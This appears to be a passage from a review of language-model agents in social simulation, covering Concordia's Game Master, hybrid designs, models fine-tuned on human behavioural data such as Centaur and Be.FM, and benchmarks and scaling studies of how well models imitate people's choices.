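A simulation also needs a way to determine what happens when an agent acts. In Smallville, a server program tracked the agents' locations and moved them around the map, while the language model chose their destinations and updated the state of objects. If an agent named Isabella made espresso, the model changed the coffee machine's state to brewing. Some agents walked into shops after closing time because neither the code nor the prompt included the rule about opening hours.

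Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, can give the whole job to a language model. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, borrowed the idea of a Game Master from tabletop role-playing games, where one player narrates the world. An agent states what it is trying to do in ordinary English. The Game Master then writes a sentence about what actually happens:

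$$e_t \sim p\big(\cdot \mid f^e(z_t),\, a_t\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the attempted action, $z_t$ is the Game Master's description of the current world, $f^e$ formats that description as a prompt, and $p$ is the language model, which produces the event $e_t$. The Game Master records the event, updates the world and reports the event to the agents who would have noticed it. In the earlier notation, a language model now supplies both $\ell$ and $g$, the rule for the environment.

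In Concordia, a language model called the Game Master narrates what happens, so the simulation can handle actions nobody anticipated. If an agent named Ruth asks her neighbour's son to collect her tablets, a fixed program needs a rule for errands, but the Game Master can decide that he agrees and gets back by four. It might also have him return with change from money Ruth never had. Concordia therefore has grounded variables, quantities such as cash or votes that the Game Master must track and check, so the Game Master can reject a payment that an agent can't afford.

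Concordia's designers later let users choose any balance between free narration and strict rules. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* by Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), users do this by replacing parts of the Game Master, some of which are ordinary code and some of which query a language model. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses Concordia to recreate psychology experiments. The simulated participants describe their intentions freely, but the Game Master keeps every outcome within the laboratory procedure.

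### The two traditions compared

| | Hand-written rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of behaviour | The modeller's theory or data about the choice | Patterns in training text, steered by a prompt |
| Free parameters | Numbers, which a computer can search | Mainly wording, memory settings and choice of model |
| New situations | Someone must write a new rule | A description in words is enough to get a response |
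| Cost per decision in the Schelling test | About 5 millionths of a second | About 7 seconds |
| Repeating a run | Identical with the same random numbers | May differ even with the same settings |
| Explanation | Readers can trace a result to a rule | The agent's stated reason may not be the cause |
| A failed run | Casts doubt on a known rule or number | Casts doubt on the model, prompt, memory and parsing together |

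The best argument for using a language model is the range of situations and behaviour it can handle. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on research by Park and others, accepts that hand-written rules are easier to interpret but argues that they limit the settings in which agents can act and oversimplify people. Vezhnevets and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a game theorist must specify in advance what each combination of choices is worth to everyone, which is hard when people are still working out what they value. Agents in their Concordia library instead choose actions by answering what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does here. This suits customary behaviour, such as tipping or queuing, better than maximising a payoff does.

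Using a language model also partly answers the complaint that agent-based modellers choose a different arbitrary rule for every kind of agent, because one model can play shoppers, bankers and politicians. But the arbitrary choices return in the prompt and the memory settings, as the wedding example showed, and there they are harder to calibrate. A computer can search a range of thresholds because 0.4 lies between 0.3 and 0.5, but "careful with money" and "thrifty" have no such order. The modeller must also check whether telling an agent to avoid risk makes it do so. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) puts rule-based and language-model players into the same game. The rule-based players have explicit numbers for their production and attack preferences, but the language-model players have no matching numbers to set.

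The breadth of a language model's training data is a problem as well as a strength. The data includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and probably of Schelling's segregation model too. If language-model residents segregate, the pattern may come from their interactions or from the model reproducing Schelling's result. Vezhnevets and colleagues list this issue as unsolved, though they report that many researchers disguise the game by changing its story and keeping its incentives.

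Rule-based models have less of an advantage in reproducibility than the table suggests. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, note that other researchers could almost never replicate the older rule-based models, and that some findings were software bugs. Rules are reproducible in principle, if the modeller publishes them in full. For language models, *VISA* (2026), a proposed standard for describing simulations, asks modellers to record the exact model version, prompt and seed, but says this can't guarantee reproducibility because versions drift and the same prompt can produce different answers. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by saving every decision, so they can replay a run exactly up to a chosen step, change one thing, and compare what follows. Any new decision still involves chance.

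### Whether agents need explicit reasoning

The main objection to language-model agents is that their results are harder to explain. When a rule-based simulation succeeds, researchers at least know which rules were enough to produce the outcome, whereas success with a language model shows only that some unknown rule inside it was enough. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models may make agents more realistic while worsening the old difficulty of tying simulations to evidence.

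Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* that an agent can give plausible replies without holding stable beliefs, so it may back a policy in one conversation and oppose it in the next for no traceable reason. They imagine a town meeting on flood insurance at which simulated farmers, planners and low-income renters all agree on one subsidy, and nobody mentions displacement or local taxes. They propose giving each agent an explicit map of its beliefs and of what it thinks causes what. An agent with views on housing density and on public transport could then combine them to judge a plan for flats near a station.

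One reply is that real people contradict themselves and often invent their reasons afterwards. Li and colleagues accept this, and ask only that a researcher be able to see how an agent came to contradict itself and what would change its mind. A harder problem is where the map comes from. If the modeller draws it, the old objection that the rules are arbitrary applies again. If a language model extracts it from interviews, someone has to check that the map governs what the agent does.

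Inspecting the agents matters more for some uses than for others. If agents have matched patients' reactions to several past fee changes, a pharmacy could reasonably rely on them for another small change without knowing how they work. No such test exists for a policy unlike anything in the record, so confidence has to come from understanding the mechanism. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) proposes a different way to gain that understanding, by studying the language model's internal workings and adjusting what drives the agents. That could weaken the objection, but researchers would still need to compare the mechanism they found with how people make decisions.

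### The hybrid design

Many of these problems shrink if the language model does less. In a hybrid simulation, code handles everything that has a definite answer, such as accounts, stock, distances and the order of events, and the language model only makes the judgements. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar division in *Behavioral Simulation*, with formal rules for the system and foundation models for individual behaviour.

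For the pharmacy, code would store the fee, Ruth's bank balance, the courier's capacity and the length of the queue. The language model would see the relevant facts and decide only whether Ruth chooses delivery or the counter. Code would then charge her, load the van and recalculate the queue. The model could not create money, and any error in the accounts would be an ordinary software bug. In one step of Zhang and colleagues' Chicago housing example, 93 households decided to move and the environment's code carried out 37 of the moves.

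The Schelling experiment followed the same principle. The language model could only add one to a count of similar or different neighbours, so Blando and colleagues could test its counting separately and classify each failure as a wrong count, a missing answer or a stall. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) applies the principle to simulated policy by having the language model assess the situation. It warns that if the model sets the parameters directly, nobody can trace decisions to explicit rules.

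A hybrid can also mix language-model agents with rule-based ones. Zhang and colleagues cut the cost by using language models only for a small core of influential social-media users and simple rules for the rest. Since both kinds of agent return the same type of answer, a modeller can replace Ruth with a simple rule and compare both versions with real patients. If the language model predicts the patients' behaviour no better than the rule does, there is little reason to pay for it.

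The hybrid limits agents to the options the modeller lists. An agent that must choose between delivery and the counter cannot send the neighbour's son, and if many patients would do that, the simulation will leave it out. The modeller can add "ask someone else" to the list, but must first think of it or find it by letting a few agents answer freely.

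## Training models on records of human behaviour

In the simulations described so far, the language model learned from general text, and only a prompt made it act as Ruth. Simile and several university groups also continue training an existing language model on records of what people chose or answered, which produces a behavioural foundation model.

### What general text leaves out

Park told Sequoia Capital that training on web text leaves a "say-do gap" between what people say and what they do. Ruth may write on a forum that home delivery sounds wonderful but keep collecting her tablets in person because she likes the pharmacist, and the web would have no record of those visits.

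Developers then train the model further to give correct answers, which makes it a better assistant but doesn't make it better at imitating Ruth. Park told Latent Space that during his time at Stanford he often walked 40 minutes home because walking helped him think. He expects that a model, if asked how he would get home, would suggest a taxi or a bus.

General models also give too narrow a range of answers. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on economic games and personality questions. The standard deviation of answers from six leading general models was only 53 to 70 per cent of the human figure. In one game, a player decides how much of $100 to give to a stranger. All nine commercial models differed from the human distribution by the same 25.8 points on a 100-point scale, as they would if all nine gave the same amount every time. The benchmark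 doesn't show which stage of training narrows the answers.

Language models also have trouble predicting how people respond when conditions change. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which language models exaggerated the effects of experimental treatments two- to tenfold and got the direction wrong 10 to 32 per cent of the time.

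### The training step

Researchers first write each record as text. For Ruth, it might describe the $5 fee and the queue, and end with "You choose" followed by her recorded choice, "the counter". The model reads everything up to the choice and assigns a probability to each option. The training program then computes the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(y_m \mid x_m)$$

Here $x_m$ is the text before choice $m$, $y_m$ is what the person chose, $M$ is the number of choices, and $\theta$ is the set of model weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The logarithm is natural.

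Suppose the model gives the counter a probability of 0.2 and delivery 0.8. Ruth chose the counter, so the loss is $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61. The program calculates how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. After one step, the probability of the counter might be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

If 100 patients face the same text and 70 choose the counter, a model that gives the counter a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. At 0.99 the loss is 1.39, because the model gave delivery a probability of only 0.01 and 30 patients chose it. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the probability is exactly 0.7, so this kind of training pushes the model towards the real split. Scoring by correct guesses instead favours a model that always answers "the counter", which is right 70 times in 100, over one that draws its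 answers in the true proportions, which is right only about 58 times. The first model is better at guessing individuals, but it predicts no deliveries, so it can't be used to estimate how many vans the courier needs.

### Centaur

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. Many of the experiments test learning and decision-making, for example by having participants choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, and others test memory or planning. The researchers transcribed every experiment by hand, with one document for each participant's whole session.

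Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and leaves its weights $W$ as they were. The researchers added small trainable matrices, called adapters, to each layer:

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

$X$ is the layer's input, $Y$ is its output, and $\alpha$ scales the adapters' contribution. $L_1$ has only eight columns and $L_2$ only eight rows, so the adapters have few weights to train. For a $W$ of 10,000 by 10,000, they would have 160,000 weights, compared with 100 million in $W$. Across Centaur, they amount to 0.15 per cent of the original weights. The loss covered only the words that recorded participants' choices, not the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor, and longer training led to overfitting.

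The researchers held out data from 10 per cent of participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside Psych-101 and compared it with Llama and with 14 established cognitive and statistical models, each designed for a particular kind of task. The table gives the average loss per choice, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
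| Familiar task with a new story, magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, after training with two or with more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the cognitive models. On the logic questions, Centaur assigned 19 per cent and Llama 15 per cent. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

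The cognitive models were at a disadvantage because each used one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from earlier choices in the session. In the slot-machine test, which had three machines, the cognitive model also had to use parameters fitted to a two-machine game. Its loss of 0.98 was only slightly better than the 1.10 that random guessing gives. Centaur's performance also varies widely between tasks, which the average does not show. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that Centaur accounts for just under 10 per cent of the variation in human choices on some tasks and over 90 per cent on others.

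In these tests Centaur predicted each choice after reading the participant's real earlier choices. An agent in a simulation must instead rely on its own earlier choices, so mistakes can build up. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own earlier choices in a few tasks. In a slot-machine game it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In a planning task, some runs repeated whatever had been rewarded, some planned ahead and some mixed the two, as human participants do. These results are the most relevant evidence for simulation, but they cover very few of the 160 experiments.

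### The dispute over Centaur

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, and could be prompted to give a reaction time of one millisecond in another test (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, *Science* news). He concludes that nobody should trust it beyond its training data. This counts against the claim by Binz and colleagues that Centaur covers any experiment expressible in natural language. In a simulation, an agent that never forgets a price or a late parcel would react differently from a real customer.

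*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises another objection, that hidden regularities in Psych-101 could explain some of Centaur's accuracy. For example, if participants in some task usually repeat their last choice, a model can do well by copying it and ignoring the question. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) checked in their preprint, *Centaur*, whether Llama had already memorised the experiments from the web and found no sign of it, but that check doesn't rule out regularities within Psych-101. The tests on new experiments are a better answer, though habits such as repeating the last choice could carry over to those too.

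Most of the criticism concerns what kind of model Centaur is. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) imagines a demon that compares the experiments as Centaur receives them, as text. In all 12,720 pairs the demon finds the same task, continuing a text, so Centaur would have mastered one task, not 160. The paper accepts that such models may get steadily better at prediction, but only for behaviour that can be put into words. Binz and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias and want to add other kinds of data.

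*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and that the same training method would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that didn't come from people. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35 per cent. This result shows that the trained model is specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about the method.

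Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a tool for finding theories, and describe turning it into a theory as the next step. In their example, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. An AI model read the records and proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if the products tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, and found that people had sometimes picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted mixture of the two strategies scored 71.7, matching Centaur. A modeller could use this mixture directly in an agent-based model.

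Even some critics value the data. *Centaur: A model without a theory* calls Psych-101 a valuable resource for training and testing language models.

### Adding the person to the record

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the participants in Psych-101 come mostly from rich Western countries, and that the dataset lacks information about them such as age, personality and income. Centaur, which was trained on Psych-101, therefore can't use a simulated person's age to predict what they will do.

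Be.FM, a family of models from the University of Michigan, Stanford and the games platform MobLab, includes such information. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Be.FM*, write behaviour as

$$y = F(K, x, c)$$

where $y$ is the choice, $x$ the person's characteristics, $c$ the situation and $K$ general knowledge about behaviour. They sort the data that could teach a model this function into four kinds. Research literature supplies $K$. Experiments record what people did in a controlled situation, and surveys record what they say about themselves. Observational data, such as shopping or browsing logs, show behaviour in ordinary life, but the first version of Be.FM used none. It learned from 2,703 economics papers, 82,057 observations of 68,780 people playing economic games, and the answers of 17,667 people to a 50-question personality test.

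The researchers compared the spread of Be.FM's answers with that of real answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. In the game of giving money to a stranger, the distance was 6.1 for the larger Be.FM model and 25.9 for the Llama model it came from. Be.FM came closer than its starting model in most of the games, but not when it played someone deciding which offers to accept. The training data included games of the same kinds, so the test doesn't measure how Be.FM would do in an unfamiliar game.

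Be.FM's results on personality were more mixed. The larger model predicted five personality scores from a person's age, race and gender. The distance between predicted and real distributions fell from 4.06 to 1.68, but the average error for an individual rose slightly, from 7.05 to 7.27 points on a scale from 10 to 50. The correlation between predicted and real scores was 0.13, where 1 would be perfect. The model had learned how personality scores are distributed but very little about individuals' scores, probably because age, race and gender reveal so little about personality. Sang (2025) adds in the University of Michigan article *AI that thinks like us* that the model is not yet designed to forecast events such as elections.

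### SOCRATES and unseen experiments

Kolluri and colleagues trained their SOCRATES models on social-science experiments instead of games. The totals for their dataset, SocSci210, match the figures reported for CVS Health's twins. All 210 experiments used nationally representative samples and come from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, an archive supported by the US National Science Foundation. An AI program turned each study into records, each containing one participant's demographic details, the material they saw and their answer.

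The researchers trained on 170 studies and tested on the other 40. They used the loss described above and, separately, a contrastive method that trains the model to prefer a person's real answer over a different answer someone else gave to the same question. Individual accuracy here includes partial credit for near misses, so an answer one step away on a seven-point scale scores 83 per cent.

| On 40 unseen studies | Individual accuracy (%) | Distance from real distribution |
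|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 61.2 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| The same model after ordinary training | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| The same model after contrastive training | 74.0 | 0.181 |
| Real answers, resampled | Not applicable | 0.125 |

Before training, the Qwen model matched the real distributions no better than uniform guessing. Ordinary training closed about two-thirds of the gap to the resampled real answers, which show how much the data vary by chance. But it made individual predictions worse because, as in the example of the 70 and 30 patients, a model that reproduces the minority's answers will often assign them to the wrong people.

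Kolluri and colleagues also held back some conditions (the versions of the material that different participants saw) from studies that were otherwise in the training data. For these conditions, the distance for a smaller Llama model fell by 71 per cent, from 0.219 to 0.063, which was better than the 0.090 for the resampled answers. For unseen questions from studies in the training data, it fell by 49 per cent.

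The result for conditions may not be strong evidence of causal fidelity. Suppose a new message moves the average answer on a seven-point scale from 4.0 to 4.1. A model that had learned the usual answers from the study's other conditions could predict no effect from the message and still come very close to the real average. To test causal fidelity, researchers would have to compare the sizes of the simulated and real effects. The archive also covers only Americans and closed questions, and the models stopped improving once they had data from about 10 per cent of the participants. Kolluri and colleagues suspect that their models were too small to use the rest.

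### Predicting a person and predicting a group

BehaviorBench, by much of the Be.FM team, tests both abilities on the same tasks. Huang and colleagues compared 20 models on 12 tasks, including games, personality surveys, economics problems and guessing a person's age.

Claude Opus 5 ranked first at predicting individuals and third at predicting distributions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second on individuals and first on distributions. Centaur ranked second on distributions but 18th on individuals. The spread of its answers was 93 per cent of the human spread, but its average was further from the human average than that of Opus 5. Specialised training on one kind of record also transferred poorly. When models had to predict a five-option survey answer from demographics, the SOCRATES models and Centaur were right about 24 or 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing and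 32 per cent for the best general model.

No model did well in absolute terms. Even when given a person's other 49 answers to the personality test, the best model predicted the remaining one correctly only 49 per cent of the time. Some of the error may come from inconsistency in people's own answers, which no model could predict. When models predicted the distribution of answers, the smallest distance from the human distribution on each task was on average 4.6 times what chance variation among the human answers would produce.

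Huang and colleagues also had the models state the distribution of answers directly, for example that 20 per cent of people would choose the first option. Most general models did better this way than when they answered as one person at a time. Centaur did the opposite, ranking second on simulated answers and last on stated distributions. For a question about a subpopulation, such as what share of patients over 65 would accept delivery, asking a general model once for percentages may therefore work better than simulating thousands of patients. This can't replace the simulated patients in an ecosystem, because they have to interact.

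The researchers then trained two open models on 649,394 examples from games, surveys and papers. This broader mixture improved distributional scores by 46 to 63 per cent and individual scores by 4 to 12 per cent, whereas ordinary training on SocSci210 had not improved both. The people in the test had not appeared in training, but most of the tasks had, so the gains mainly apply to new people in familiar situations.

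### Simile's three kinds of data

Park told Latent Space that Simile uses interviews, observed behaviour and randomised trials. Each interview starts with the person's life story, because details such as a childhood memory or a hard decision are difficult to infer from anything else. The 1,052-person interview study opened the same way. Simile is also training an automated interviewer to learn as much as possible in the least time. Observed behaviour includes purchases and web data, which show how often people do things.

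Park considers randomised trials the most important kind of record. Observed behaviour can mislead a model because the people who choose an option may differ from those who don't. For example, patients who sign up for home delivery may be better organised. A trial that assigns the delivery fee at random makes the two groups alike on average. If uptake is 42 per cent without the fee and 30 per cent with it, the fee accounts for the 12-point difference. The training loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts uptake 12 points higher for "free" than for "$5". For a change that nobody has tried, the model has to generalise from other changes.

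Trials also help with the gap between what people say and what they do, if their choices have consequences. Simile invites people to a simulated online shop and sends them whatever they buy. It also has a collection of social-science and pricing trials, and has talked with CVS about using its customer records.

According to Park, Simile always trains one model to predict how a described subpopulation will respond to a question or situation, and another to predict how a particular person will. He says that frontier models predict people with 50 to 60 per cent accuracy for the general population and as little as 20 to 30 per cent for niche groups, while Simile aims for 85 per cent. The company is the only source for these claims. Park didn't say which test produced the figures for frontier models, and BehaviorBench doesn't include Simile's commercial models. SOCRATES, which Park helped to build,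 is public, but he says that Simile doesn't sell it.

In SOCRATES, ordinary training worked best for distributions and contrastive training for individuals, which is a reason to have two models. But Huang and colleagues improved on both counts with a single model, so a second may be unnecessary once the training data are broad enough.

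## Whether larger models imitate people better

AI companies keep training larger general models. If size alone makes a model better at imitating people, simulators will improve without anyone collecting records of behaviour. Otherwise, data such as Simile's will be essential.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law links a model's error to the resources that went into training it. The usual form is

$$\log L = \beta \log C + \alpha$$

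where $L$ is the loss on test data and $C$ is the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The constant $\alpha$ sets the starting level, and $\beta$ is negative if compute helps. Suppose $\beta$ is −0.25 and a model trained with $10^{18}$ operations has a loss of 0.80. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.25}$, or 0.56, which gives 0.45. Another tenfold increase gives 0.25. The points lie on a straight line if both axes of the graph are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining error, so the gains shrink and the loss never reaches zero.

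When predicting people's choices, the loss usually can't come close to zero. For the 100 patients of whom 70 chose the counter, the lowest possible loss was 0.61. A straight trend line measured well above that minimum must flatten as it approaches it.

### The study of 85 models

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a law holds for imitating people. The study used 85 models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, from a suite built for scaling research. The models share an architecture and learned from the same collection of web text, using $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ training operations. The same number of operations can train a small model on a lot of text or a larger one on less, so the researchers fitted the line through the best combination at each number of operations.

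| Source of the task | What the model predicts | r² |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 17 countries and regions | How a group's answers divide among the options, given traits such as age, education and religiosity | 0.85 |
| Psych-101, the experiments used to train Centaur | A participant's next choice, given earlier choices and rewards | 0.97 |
| Americans' Changing Lives, a panel study that began in 1986 | A person's answer in 2019, given answers from earlier years | 0.88 |

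The loss fell steadily with compute on all three tasks. An r² of 0.97 means that the straight line accounts for 97% of the variation in loss, so compute predicts the loss very well, but the loss itself may still be high. None of these models had extra training on human records, so any skill they have comes from web text.

The 85 models are too small to be useful simulators, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Yi models. They chose base models, which developers have not yet trained to be assistants, because that training narrows the spread of answers. The models had been built in different ways, so the researchers compared them by general ability, a single score summarising tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They also measured how loss relates to accuracy to estimate how accurate a larger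 model would be.

### Where scale helped little

General ability accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how well the open-weight models reproduced survey answers from Canada, but 8 per cent for Myanmar and 6 per cent for Pakistan. Ziems and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. In a sample of a billion tokens (words or parts of words), they found 27,107 mentions of large Canadian cities and 761 of large cities in Myanmar. Across regions, the link between general ability and imitation tended to be stronger where city names appeared more often (a correlation of 0.7). A model that does better on general tests will therefore probably imitate Canadians better, but it isn't safe to assume the same for Pakistanis. Among the 85 matched models, more compute did improve imitation for Myanmar, with an r² of 0.9.

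The remaining errors are large. The survey task uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of real people who give answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the share the model predicts. The lowest average error that any of the open-weight models achieved was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an error of 0.23 corresponds to predicting 80 to 20, and 0.48 to predicting 89 to 11.

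Ziems and colleagues expect scale alone to bring no improvement on at least a third of the tasks in the psychology experiments. In one task, participants choose between slot machines whose payouts are related, so trying one gives information about the others. The loss on this task did not fall as compute grew. Larger models also came no closer to people's typical aversion to risk, which is a serious gap for simulations of insurance, saving or investment.

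Larger models might only need some training on the experiments to imitate people better. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 and tested them on the five weakest tasks. The largest model did significantly better than the smallest on only one, an experiment about how patience relates to exploring new options. Size made no reliable difference on the other four, which included risky choice and the related slot machines. It did help on two comparison tasks that had scaled well before, so the training method was working. This is good evidence against easy gains from size, but the models were small and each was trained on only 16 million tokens. Much larger models or much more data might still make a difference.

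Progress was slowest on the panel study. The best open-weight model, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted 65 per cent of the 2019 answers correctly. Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much compute, and that accuracy would never pass 77 per cent.

### Checking the extrapolations

For Myanmar, the study estimates that the survey error would approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute ($10^{0.48/0.25} = 83$, where 0.48 is the current error and 0.25 is the slope of the Myanmar scaling law). The estimate holds only if the error keeps falling by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute. With still more compute, the same trend would make the error negative, which is impossible for this measure.

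The scaling law that the study states is a power law, and there the slope applies to the logarithm of the error. With 83 times the compute, the error would be

$$0.48 \times 83^{-0.25} = 0.16$$

That is a third of the original. On the evenly divided question, the model would still predict 76 to 24. Halving the error again would take another 16 times the compute, and reducing it from 0.48 to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times. An error of 0.05 is also about the lowest we could measure for the smallest groups. Some had only 30 respondents, so on a four-option question even a model that predicted the true shares exactly would differ from the recorded answers by about that much.

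The 77 per cent ceiling on the panel study has a similar problem. The figure comes from assuming that accuracy keeps rising by 5 points for every 0.36 fall in the loss, so that cutting the loss from its present 0.9 to zero would add 12.5 points. But a model with zero loss would be certain of every answer and always right, so the relationship can't stay linear all the way to zero, and the true ceiling is unknown.

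Ziems and colleagues advise treating these figures as rough magnitudes. They cite a scaling law that predicted a model's loss to within 0.2 per cent at 300 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it, but their own extrapolations go much further. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Yi 1.5 34B took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, roughly 7,000 times the most used for any of the 85 models. Ziems and colleagues expect that simulating people in regions such as Canada and China will become cheaper, faster and more reliable than surveying them. The measured trends justify using simulations to try out a questionnaire, but the claim about reliability depends on the extrapolations.

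### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, compared 45 models, most of them trained as assistants, on 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks. The models had to predict how a group's answers divide among the options. The score compares a model's error with that of an even split:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

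$P$ is the real distribution, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ the even split, and TVD is the total variation distance that Simile also uses. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model no better than an even split scores 0. In the earlier example, where patients split 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the agents' distance was 0.10. An even split would be 0.167 away, so the agents score 40. (To avoid dividing by zero, the benchmark uses the average distance for each dataset in the denominator.)

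The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. But a model can score 40 and still have a distance well below Park's threshold of 0.15, as in the example, because real answers are often fairly evenly spread.

Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, although the gains seem to slow in the larger Qwen2.5 assistant models. Among these models, the score rose from −12.0 at 3 billion parameters to 23.8 at 32 billion, or about 10 points per doubling. It reached only 27.6 at 72 billion, or about 3 points per doubling.

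Letting a model reason at greater length before answering made little difference.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.89 | 33.16 |
| o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |

Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes the answers too rational, when people mostly rely on rules of thumb. Four models are a small sample, but paying for more reasoning doesn't seem to improve the simulation.

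Training a model to be an assistant raised its scores by up to 40 points over the base model on questions where nearly all people agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the assistant did worse than its base model. Centaur, which was trained on data from experiments instead, kept its base model's ability to represent disagreement but scored 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the assistant version of the same Llama model.

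Models also did worse on questions where subpopulations differ. Describing a group by its religious practice lowered the score by 9.9 points, and describing it by age lowered it by 1.5. Companies that want large simulated populations in order to examine particular groups can expect less accuracy for those groups than for the public as a whole.

### Newer models

Unlike those two studies, BehaviorBench included the leading models of 2026, and Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. Other tests from 2026 show no steady improvement from one release to the next.

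*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 tests of imitation into one index. GPT-5.5 averaged 65.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.8 and Claude Opus 4.7 65.5. OSim, the paper's own model with only 8 billion parameters, averaged 64.6 after training on 21 million records of human interaction and then on the separate tasks. The starting model had scored 26.9. Most of the tests used no more than 100 questions, so gaps of a point are too small to be meaningful. OSim had also been trained on training data for most of the same tests, which makes the tie less impressive. Better evidence comes from an unfamiliar task, playing customers of shops and airlines, where its reactions matched those of real people almost as closely as real people matched each other.

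*MIMESIS* (2026) reports 65.7 on the same index for a model with 9 billion parameters and 64.9 for Claude Opus 5. It also gives OSim 58.8, while the other paper gives it 64.6, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable and can't show whether Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.7.

In the customer test from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), real people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66.0, while two later Claude models, 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, scored lower, at 60.3 and 59.2. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared 12 models on security and privacy behaviour. OpenAI's smaller models averaged 60.3 and its larger ones 56.5.

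Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave 47 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and a 68-question survey about work. The newest release did worse than an earlier one by more than chance would explain in five of ten product lines, and it did not do better by that much in any of them. GPT-6.1 Sol came last. Much of its deficit came from the least stable part of the score, and a second sample of real people scored below the best models, so the ranking of any one model is doubtful. The pattern across the ten product lines is more reliable, at least for this survey.

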